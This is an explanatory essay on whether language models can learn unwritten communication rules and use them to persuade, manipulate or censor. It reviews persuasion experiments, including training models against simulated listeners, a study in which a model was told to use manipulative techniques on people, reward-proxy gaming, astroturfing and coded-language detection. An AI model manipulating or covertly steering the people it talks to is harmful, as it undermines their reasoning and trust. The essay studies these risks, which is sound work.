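# Can language models learn the unstated rules of human communication and use them to persuade, censor or manipulate?

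## The claim and the steps it depends on

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which produce each reply by predicting what should follow the conversation so far. Companies build these models from enormous quantities of human writing, which includes people explaining, apologising, haggling, selling and lying. Since at least 2021, researchers have asked whether a program built from such writing could become a tool for steering the people who talk to it.

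The argument that language models could do this is roughly as follows. People follow rules when they communicate, and nobody has written down many of them, such as how to turn down an invitation without giving offence or when a question is really an order. The rules change slowly, and a vast amount of text shows people following them. A model trained on enough text can therefore learn them, including rules that its users could not state. Whoever controls the model can then use the rules to sell those users things, to find and delete messages in which they only hint at their meaning, or to make them distrust one another.

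The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the broadest version of the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he argued that AI's command of language threatens human identity because people have always used words to organise society. All Israel News' *Bestselling Israeli author Harari warns AI will become Scripture's new master* condenses the argument to "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026) summarises a mechanism Harari added in August, which is that AI systems could use information about their users to sway public debate.

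Anyone who makes this work stands to make a lot of money. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early paper on this concern, put advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, or about 0.75% of world output. But Harari's version of the claim goes straight from arranging words well to having power over readers, and much can go wrong in between. Jones and Bergen (2024) reviewed the research in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* and took seriously the possibility that language models would have little effect. Advertisers and campaigners have refined their craft for generations, so a model may not improve on the best messages people already write. And if both sides of an argument use one, the effects may cancel out.

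### From predicting words to pursuing a goal

A story might contain the lines "It was past midnight. The host yawned and mentioned her early start, and the guests reached for their ..." The next word should be a noun and, given the story's style, probably an everyday noun rather than a technical one. "Glasses" and "phones" would both fit, but "coats" is the best guess because, by an unstated social convention, a host who brings up tomorrow morning is asking people to leave.

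During training, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "coats" a 2% chance, the penalty is 3.9; at 60%, it is 0.5. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this on more text. Engineers never enter a rule about hosts, but any regularity that improves the guess lowers the penalty, so over hundreds of billions of words the procedure tends to build such regularities into the model, though it isn't guaranteed to. A model might also predict "coats" only because late evenings and coats often appear together in stories, and it takes purpose-built tests to distinguish that shortcut from a grasp of the hint.

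*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict what people consider appropriate. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Americans rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 9, and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, estimated the average rating. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios and were closer to the average than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Three later models outperformed between 96% and 98.7% of the participants.

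That comparison slightly favors the models, because they were told to guess the average rating while the participants gave their own. A person with unusual taste in manners would score worse even if they knew what everyone else thinks. Some of the models' errors are strange. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while Americans rated it 6.4. The comparison also covers only American norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies and finds that models understate how much norms differ between them. A model posing as a local in another country is therefore likely to make mistakes.

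So far the model only continues text, and it will continue an insult as readily as a thank-you letter. Post-training, a further round of training after the model has learned from text, gives it a direction. In a common version, people see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, so that it gives each reply a score R. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices:

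P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If the two replies have equal scores, people choose A half the time. A one-point lead means that they choose A 73% of the time, and a three-point lead means 95%. The language model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A second term usually penalises the model for writing too differently from how it wrote before, which keeps the replies in recognisable human language.

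The score used in this training does not have to measure helpfulness. If engineers replace "which reply do you prefer?" with "which reply moved you towards this policy?", the same steps train a model to persuade. British researchers have built a reward model for persuasion, and a commercial advertising system has learned from clicks. Jones and Bergen compare persuasion to Go, a board game that researchers have trained programs to play far better than they can themselves. A model rewarded for persuading might likewise find arguments that work on people for reasons its makers cannot understand.

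### Why a conversation is harder to train on than chess

The comparison with board games is useful partly because of where it fails. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and began with random moves. It played against itself, and each game was scored under the rules as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. After four hours of chess training it had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve openings that human players use most. It needed no examples of human play because good chess follows from the rules.

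English can't be derived from a short set of rules. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that a program trained only against itself, in a cooperative game where players can freely exchange messages, would almost certainly not learn English. Two copies of the program can use any code they both understand.

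Experiments with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, provide evidence for this. Researchers often use a version without messages, in which players signal only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a self-taught agent called DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game, a single DORA agent did no better than average against opponents built from records of human play, because it had learned habits that worked only among copies of itself.

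Bakhtin and colleagues fixed the problem by using human data. Their agent maximises its expected score minus λ times a measure of how far its play departs from a model of human play. With a large λ the agent plays much as people do, and with a small λ it plays to win and follows convention less closely. Two versions entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both averaged a higher score than everyone else who played more than two games. Post-trained chatbots also combine a record of human behaviour with a reward. They learn the conventions from the record, but the reward causes trouble in conversation.

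*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields in which a computer can check an answer: mathematics, program code, formal logic, questions with an answer in a database, and games. Persuasion is not on the list, and it doesn't belong there, because a computer can't observe a change of mind. Someone who types "good point" may be convinced, or polite, or hoping to end the chat. Even sincere agreement may not last. If it does, the person might have changed their mind without the conversation, and only a comparison with similar people who didn't have one can settle that. Feedback on persuasion is therefore slow and noisy, and it costs money, whereas AlphaZero got the correct result of every game for free.

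Developers can use proxies for whether a message changed someone's mind. Clicks are cheap to collect in large numbers, but people also click out of curiosity or irritation. Upvotes on a forum show what its members approve of, which may not be what changed anyone's mind. Survey answers before and after a conversation measure persuasion most closely, but researchers have to pay for each one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that every reward is a proxy when there is no checkable answer, and that a model can score well on the proxy without getting better at the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, warns that even an automatic check that is cheap and perfectly repeatable can differ from the goal.

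A newer stand-in is a simulated listener. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had one language model try to persuade another, which played a person with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. Because a final yes or no would not show which remarks had helped persuade the listener, the researchers copied the conversation after each reply and asked the listener in the copy three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was now more open to the proposal. They subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" and rewarded the persuader for the change since the previous turn. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained on outcomes alone and 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. *Towards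 Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that training against a simulated listener also made a small model more persuasive, though still less persuasive than the leading models of the time.

This makes practicing persuasion almost as quick and inexpensive as practicing chess. But the listeners in these figures are programs, so a persuader that excels against them has learned how a model predicts people will react. Testing whether people actually react that way requires the slow and expensive measurement that the simulation was meant to avoid.

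### What has to be true

Put together, the claim needs four things to hold:

1. Models can learn the rules of communication, the unwritten ones included.
2. The rules stay still long enough for that knowledge to be of use.
3. Knowing the rules gives influence, so that people think or act differently as a result.
4. The influence reaches people, in numbers large enough to matter.

Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold. A model may understand slang well but miss much of it six months later because speakers have changed it, perhaps deliberately to avoid being monitored. It may understand people well but fail to influence them, or influence everyone it talks to but reach very few people.

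Research covers these steps very unevenly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments pay people to sit through the message, so they measure only acceptance. Outside a study, campaigns spend heavily to get voters' attention. Censorship has a different third step, because a censor has to recognise and remove a message but need not convince anybody.

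### Persuasion, manipulation, censorship

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the unfair kind. Jones and Bergen distinguish it from rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, so that people understand how and why they changed their minds. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation, since a selective use of facts can mislead even when every sentence is true.

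A before-and-after survey cannot distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates harm in the process (someone tried to get round your reasoning) from harm in the outcome (you ended up believing or doing something against your interest). The team at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition Google's model was told to use manipulative techniques; in another it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The researchers counted the manipulative techniques and separately measured how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so the size of the effect cannot prove whether the model manipulated people. Outcomes also matter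 in law, because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which leaves out attempts that fail.

Censorship is when a state, or a company acting for a state or for itself, controls what people can publish or find out. Hard censorship is visible, as when a platform deletes a post or a chatbot refuses to answer a question. In soft censorship, a chatbot might give a fluent answer that omits or slants the sensitive part, leaving no visible gap.

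An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or debate while hiding who is behind it. It can work without good arguments. Burtell and Woodside describe "astroturfing", in which hired posters flood a discussion to make a view look popular. People tend to conform to what they believe others think, so a false impression of the majority can change their opinions. Language models could make astroturfing much cheaper.

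### How to read an effect size

Persuasion experiments usually report their results in percentage points. Suppose two groups rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and both start at an average of 40. One group talks to a persuader and ends at 55. The other chats about something neutral and ends at 43. The first group rose by 15 points, but the second rose by 3 without anyone trying to persuade it, so the effect of the persuasion is 12 points.

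An average effect of 12 points can arise in different ways. Everyone may have moved by 12 points, which would take a firm opponent from 10 to 22 and leave them an opponent, or 24 people in 100 may have moved by 50 points while the rest stayed put. The average therefore doesn't show how many people changed sides. Some studies count supporters instead. Chen and colleagues report that support for a policy on college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points, which means about 13 more supporters in every 100 people. The two kinds of figure look alike but can't be compared directly. Relative figures also need care, because "50% more persuasive" can describe a rise from 8 points to 12 or from 1 point to 1.5.

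Persuasive effects can also fade over time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the 0–100 design and contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (a measure of the estimate's precision) of 0.4 to 3.3. Because this interval excludes zero, some of the effect probably lasted. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval that includes zero.

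A message's total effect on opinion is its average effect per person multiplied by the number of people it reaches. A message that shifts 1,000 people by 12 points each produces 12,000 points of change, while one that shifts a million people by a tenth of a point each produces 100,000.

### Two early forecasts

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, argued that persuasion was a natural thing to build with machine learning. It pays: companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020. It also looked easy to train for. Conversations are short, feedback comes in bulk, and skilled human persuaders supply examples to imitate. Developers can ask people whether an answer convinced them far more cheaply than they can pay experts to check whether the answer was right. (They would be training on what people report, with all the problems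 of a proxy, but a proxy can be good enough to make money.)

Barnes also gave a reason for doubt. Ancestors who were easily persuaded by strangers would have fared badly, so evolution should have left people hard to manipulate, at least in short encounters with someone they have no reason to trust. Barnes therefore worried more about AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months. A LessWrong forum comment, *slightly super persuasion will do*, extends this argument, guessing that AI will surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion, because evolution honed the human mind for persuasion. The commenter then wavers, because language models already argue rather well.

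The economist Tom Cunningham was more sceptical still. In 2023 he predicted that language models of the then-current design were unlikely to write more persuasively than a skilled human. He noted that social scientists had warned of irresistible persuasion technologies for a century and had been wrong each time.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues contradict that forecast. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Part of Cunningham's point still holds, though. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared, so its advantage seems to lie in how much it can say and how fast. The results weaken the evolutionary argument but don't refute it, because people's views did shift after a short chat with a stranger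 but had mostly shifted back within a year.

Cunningham's other forecast, about censorship, starts from a distinction between properties that lie inside a message, such as whether it insults someone, and properties that depend on outside facts, such as whether a photograph is genuine. Software was approaching human accuracy on the first kind. Governments would therefore be able to identify forbidden sentiments almost perfectly, and disguising them would stop working. Cunningham expected people to respond with wording that looks harmless to the average reader but means something else to its audience. Cunningham thought this would hardly hinder a government, because a censor who discovers a code can ban it. China suppressed mentions of Winnie the Pooh once people used the bear to mock Xi Jinping, and in 2022 Hong Kong police arrested protesters for holding up blank sheets of paper.

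The blank sheet fits the forecast poorly because it has no inside properties. The police understood it only because they already knew what the protest was about, and a censor who depends on such knowledge has to acquire it again whenever people invent a new code.

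## Tests of whether models grasp what people mean but do not say

If someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and a friend replies "I have an exam tomorrow," almost everyone understands the reply as a no. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature, and pragmatics is the part of linguistics that studies how people convey and understand such meanings. If models have learned the unwritten rules of communication, they should be able to understand implicatures too.

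Most tests of this start from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people can leave so much unsaid because each assumes that the other is cooperating, which means saying what the conversation needs at that point, given its purpose. He spelled out this cooperative principle in four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
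- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

People break these maxims all the time. But because listeners expect speakers to keep them, a remark that seems to break one sends the listener looking for an explanation. The friend's reply seems to break the maxim of relation, and the listener could reason as follows:

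1. My friend has told me only about an exam, which doesn't literally answer my question.
2. I have no reason to think that my friend has stopped cooperating, so the exam should be relevant.
3. It is relevant if it keeps my friend at home, since people tend to study or go to bed early before an exam.
4. My friend knows that I can work this out and has done nothing to stop me.
5. So my friend wants me to conclude that the answer is no.

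The third step relies on a fact about exams that no dictionary or grammar contains. The conclusion is also only a good guess, because the friend could add "but I'll come for an hour" without contradicting themselves. Linguists call this cancelling the implicature.

Grice distinguished between flouting a maxim, which is blatant, and quietly violating it. In his example of flouting, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison is so uncalled for that the listener looks for a hint in it. A quiet violation can mislead. In another of Grice's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats, a driver says "I'm low on gas" and is told that there is a station around the corner. The driver will assume it is open. If the other person knows that it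 closed last year, they have deceived the driver without saying anything false. Grice said that he had described talk too narrowly, as an exchange of information, and that his scheme should also cover talk meant to influence what others do.

### Putting numbers on a hint

In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, which researchers now call the rational speech act model. Suppose you ask a flatmate about your missing biscuits and hear "I ate some of them." The sentence would still be true if the flatmate had eaten every one, but you would conclude that a few are left. With α as a measure of how strongly speakers prefer informative wording, the model is:

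L₀(s | u) ∝ truth(u, s) × P(s)

S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)^α

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u is what the speaker says, and P(s) is how likely the listener thought s was before hearing u. The truth term is 1 if u is true in s and 0 otherwise, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. L₀ is a listener who takes everything literally, S₁ is a speaker who chooses words by how well they would inform L₀, and L₁ is a listener who considers why S₁ chose those words.

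Suppose the flatmate either ate all the biscuits or left a few, you think both equally likely, and the flatmate can say only "I ate some" or "I ate all". "Some" is true either way, so the literal listener stays at 50% for each, while "all" would make that listener certain. With α at 1, a flatmate who ate everything gives "all" a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of ½, and so says "some" a third of the time. A flatmate who left a few can truthfully say only "some". When you hear "some", you compare the probability of hearing it if biscuits are left, which is 1, with the probability if they are all gone, which is ⅓, and conclude that there is a 75% chance of finding biscuits. If α is 3, the chance rises to 90%.

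The extra information comes from the sentence that the flatmate could have used but didn't, so the modeller has to list the alternatives. That is easy for the biscuits. For the exam, the modeller would need everything the friend might have said, as well as the facts that exams keep people at home and that a bare "no" sounds a little rude. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, note that researchers commonly enter these alternatives and facts by hand, which limits their models to small sets of examples. A language model can supply them for almost any conversation.

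### How much comes from prediction alone

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) adapted a test that psychologists had designed for children. In that test, one puppet asks a question such as "How do you prefer your tea?" Two others answer, one saying "With milk" and the other "In a cup", and the child points out the silly answer. The researchers expanded the 25 original dialogues to 2,250. They checked which answer each model assigned the higher probability, without asking it any questions, so guessing would score 50%.

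A small model of the GPT-2 type scored 65% when trained on at most 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and 70% when trained on up to 100 million. OLMo-1B, an open model that is tiny by current standards but was trained on 3 trillion tokens, scored 79%. Eight children aged about six or seven had scored 86% on the original dialogues. OLMo-1B did better than the children at spotting uninformative answers (76% against 58%) but much worse at spotting rude ones (67% against 93%). It may have done worse on rude answers because people do write things like "I hate it" when someone asks about a dress, and a program that predicts text learns what people say whether or not others approve.

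Eight children are a weak basis for comparison. Still, overall scores rose with the amount of text, and the models had learned some of Grice's maxims without anyone stating them, as the first step of the argument requires.

### Models against native speakers

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for testing larger models. Hu, Floyd and colleagues used short stories followed by several possible interpretations in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. Ruis, Khan and colleagues tested whether models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. The models in both studies are long obsolete. Askari and colleagues report that the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on Hu's questions about flouted maxims, and that models generally favoured the literal reading.

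Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, reused material from both studies and added harder questions in English and Mandarin. They took dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*, and asked for the right punchline, the meaning of an ironic remark, or the point of a remark that flouts a maxim. Each question had four or five options. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. These are the percentages correct:

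| | Humour, English | Irony, English | Maxims, English | Humour, Chinese | Irony, Chinese | Maxims, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six tests, even though Cao and colleagues had switched off or minimised its step-by-step reasoning. Google has since released stronger models. Gemini's lead was largest on humour, where it may have remembered the script, because the right answer was the punchline from the broadcast. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder to recognise but kept the wording. They wrote the answer options for irony and maxims themselves, so Gemini's scores on those tests are better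 evidence of skill than its humour score.

The other models' results show that the choice of model matters a lot. Meta's Llama 3.3, now an old model, did worse than random guessing on Chinese jokes. Averaged over all the tests, the four models from Chinese developers scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the four from American developers scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese. Anyone who wants to monitor or influence people in Chinese therefore has good reason to prefer a Chinese model, although eight models are too few to separate the effect of a model's origin from other differences between them.

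### When the same words mean different things

*PILAPS* has one scene for each remark, whereas *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) puts the same question in different situations. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks his daughter while she is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it means that she hasn't done hers. Because all five answer options fit the question in some situation, a model can't find the right one from the wording alone.

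On the 400 hardest questions, people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 did best among the models with 67%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 62%. Newer models have replaced all three, and the way the researchers chose the questions exaggerates the gap between models and people. They kept only questions on which at least four of five people agreed, which makes a high human score almost certain, and they chose the 400 partly because models and people had disagreed about them. On the full set of 819 questions, the older GPT-4o scored 82%.

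The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than how often they made them. In one scene, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and the older one asks confidently, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The word "confidently" had led them to treat the question as an insult. A company that used such a model to search messages for hidden hostility would wrongly flag many kind ones.

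Instructions can correct some of this. When Arai and Ren told the small GPT-5 nano to consider the question, then the situation, then what the speaker wanted, its score on the full set rose from 41% to 73%. The larger models gained little or nothing.

Models also make the opposite mistake of missing the hint altogether. *PILAPS* found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the literal reading more often than people who answered wrongly did. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with equal numbers of people in four languages on sentences containing "if". People take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" as a promise to pay only if the lawn gets mown, but they understand from "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" that the pizza is there either way. Some models followed the strict logic of "if" and ignored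 these inferences, while others applied one reading to every sentence.

The hardest material so far comes from recorded telephone calls. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise an implicature and drop it when the speaker cancels it. In one call a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play there, and the cancelling line is "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." People recognised 78% of the implicatures in such calls. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, and every other model in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did worse than a coin toss. On short invented exchanges, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on reached 81%, compared with 91% for people.

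The models and the people did slightly different tasks. The models had to call the implied statement true or false. People rated its likelihood from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a success when the average of about five ratings was above the raters' usual level. Living near a golf course is also weak evidence of playing golf, so a model that answers "false" may just be cautious. But the difference between invented and recorded speech is probably real, and it helps explain why Gemini did so well on television comedy. Scriptwriters make sure an audience will catch the hint, whereas two people on the telephone only need to understand each other.

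Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also asked the models about the implied statement alone, without the conversation. On sentences with "some", Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every answer right. Both models already favoured statements of the form "not all", so a high score on the ordinary version of that test does not necessarily mean that a model has interpreted the speaker.

### Choosing words for a listener

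A model used for censorship only has to interpret messages, but one used for persuasion has to write them. The party game Wavelength tests both skills. One player sees a number on a scale, such as from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a clue to help the other player guess it. For the number 70, one person gave the clue "early winter", and the guesses averaged 76.

In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues collected clues and guesses from 708 people and had language models both give clues and guess. Large models guessed almost as accurately as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family usually correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But the models' guesses varied less than people's, so a model like this can estimate how the average reader will take a phrase while underestimating how much readers differ. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude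 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

Giving clues was harder. For a target of 60 on the scale from short to long, the Chinese model Qwen3 32B offered "jeans", and people guessed 84. The researchers then added the rational speech act model. Qwen proposed 32 clues, and the program favoured those from which a literal listener would be most likely to recover the number:

S₁(u | s) ∝ S₀(u | s) × L₀(s | u)

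S₀ is how readily the model would offer the clue without the added calculation. With the calculation, Qwen offered "novella", and people guessed 49. When a human player offered "Hollywood movie", they guessed 59. Over all the targets, people's guesses missed by 15.5 points with Qwen's plain clues, 11.6 with clues from its best version of the calculation, and 9.0 with clues from people.

When Qwen also did the guessing, it missed by only 6.8 points with its own best clues and by 9.9 with the human ones. Qwen was therefore better than people at getting a meaning across to another copy of itself, although it had been worse than them when people did the guessing. Models that developers train to persuade simulated listeners could likewise do better than people with those listeners but worse with human ones.

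### The octopus on the cable

A high score on any of these tests does not settle whether the model understands anything. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument that it does not. They define form as the observable part of language, such as letters on a page, and meaning as the connection between form and what the speaker is trying to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Because a model trained only on text receives only form, they argue, it has nothing from which to learn that connection.

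In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen dry land taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus sends back the sort of praise that has followed such messages before. But when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't work out an answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

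One reply is that predicting text well enough may require a representation of what the text is about. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board. They found the position of the pieces encoded in the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers to encode a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. This is good evidence against the idea that such a system can learn only surface patterns. It doesn't settle much about whether a model can learn from text about real things such as bears, because a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, and no text describes the world that fully.

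Other critics reject the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text records. Most people who use the word "quark" know it only through such relations. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that people can talk about a person or thing they know almost nothing about, because they got the name from others who used it. A model's words might refer to things in the same way.

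The argument also applies less clearly to today's chatbots than to the models of 2020. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that include more than form, and developers now train models on pictures and on people's judgements of their replies. Good chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because they have read thousands of pages on bear attacks, while the octopus had only overheard two people.

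*Saying, meaning, and implicating* explains Grice's view that a speaker who means something intends the hearer to recognise that very intention. If a model has no intentions, it never means anything in this sense, whatever its score on *PILAPS*.

### Whether exploiting a convention takes understanding

The octopus's messages were good enough to persuade or deceive until the bear arrived. The islander was happy with its praise for the catapult because the islander supplied the meaning. Readers supply meaning to any fluent text, including posts from AI accounts that they mistake for people. Persuasion and deception require only a signal that reliably produces the response. Some orchids, for example, get male wasps to carry their pollen by looking and smelling like female wasps, without understanding anything about wasps. If a plan needs an intention, the person directing the model can provide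 it.

The July 2026 work by Tsvilodub and colleagues offers some evidence that models can use Grice's maxims without being able to apply them explicitly. The researchers built a program that follows Grice's reasoning in stages. One language model judged which expectation a remark had broken, another suggested what the speaker might mean, and the program then picked the best-fitting answer. In one example, Betsy is asked how Alex's performance at a talent show went and says only "Alex sang a song", which suggests that it was dull. The staged program chose the intended meaning more often than the same models did when answering in a single step. The gain came mostly from two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-4o didn't clearly benefit, and all three are now obsolete.

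The researchers then tested the program's parts separately. People rated the suggested meanings about as natural as ones that the researchers had written. The judge performed poorly. When GPT-3.5 filled the role, it reported that nearly every remark broke nearly every maxim. Removing the judge reduced the program's accuracy only slightly, as did replacing the maxims with nonsense, such as whether the answer was "relevant to building a house". Like most people who have never heard of Grice, the models could find the hint without a usable account of the rule behind it.

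Understanding matters more when the situation is new. A model that has seen many polite refusals can recognise or write another, whether or not it has learned what refusals are for. When people have only recently invented coded language to get past a censor, the model may have no earlier examples to learn from, and has to infer from the situation why they chose those words.

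## Coded language in Chinese reviews, and whether the rules stay still

The claim also depends on the rules of communication changing slowly enough for a model's knowledge of them to stay useful. Many rules do change that slowly. Readers today can follow Jane Austen's grammar without much trouble, people in conversation still mostly talk one at a time, and forms of politeness take generations to die out, as "thou" did in everyday English. But slang can date within a few years, and euphemisms wear out as they gradually take on the unpleasantness of what they name ("toilet" was once a euphemism). Political allusions can change fastest, since one event can give an innocent phrase a second meaning overnight.

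Code words change faster than grammar largely because people hiding from a censor benefit from a new word as soon as the censor recognises the old one. Speakers gain nothing from changing English word order, which would only confuse listeners. A model trained on text up to last year can therefore handle this year's grammar, but its training data may not include this year's code words.

### How "newspaper eat" comes to mean "not tasty"

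Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied the codes that Chinese-speaking customers use in Google Maps reviews of American businesses. A bad review can bring social pressure or retaliation, so some customers hide their complaints in text that looks friendly or meaningless to outsiders. One of these codes works as follows:

1. The Mandarin for "not tasty" is 不好吃, *bù hǎo chī*.
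2. Said quickly, *bù hǎo* runs together into something like *bào*.
3. *Bào* is also the sound of 报, which means "newspaper", so the reviewer can write 报吃.
4. Those two characters, translated one at a time, give "newspaper eat".

A Chinese speaker can reverse the steps, but the restaurant's owner can't. Automatic translation won't help, because literal translation produced the nonsense.

Wan and colleagues counted only deliberate disguise as coded language, so they excluded dialect and jargon, even when outsiders wouldn't understand them. They sorted the codes into seven kinds, and a review can contain more than one.

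| Kind of code | Example | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous homophone: a real phrase that sounds like another | "fried chicken" (*chǎo jī*) for "super" (*chāo jí*) | 333 |
| Non-lexical homophone: characters that make no phrase but sound like one | "grey often" (*huī cháng*) for "very" (*fēi cháng*) | 292 |
| Phonetic substitution: letters or sound symbols instead of characters | "tm" for *tā mā*, "damn" | 200 |
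| Emoji substitution | pictures for "spicy chicken" (*là jī*), meaning "trash" (*lā jī*) | 48 |
| Cipher: a whole sentence of apparent nonsense | a string of letters and stray characters | 47 |
| Orthographic substitution: symbols that look alike | 口乞 for 吃, "eat" | 34 |
| Cross-lingual phonetic encoding | "newspaper eat" | 7 |

The researchers began with 23 examples from news reports and social media. They then read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews and found only 19 with coded language, or 0.35%. To find more, they searched another 112,521 reviews for codes they already knew, added any new codes they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. This gave them 7,744 hand-checked reviews, 900 of which contained codes.

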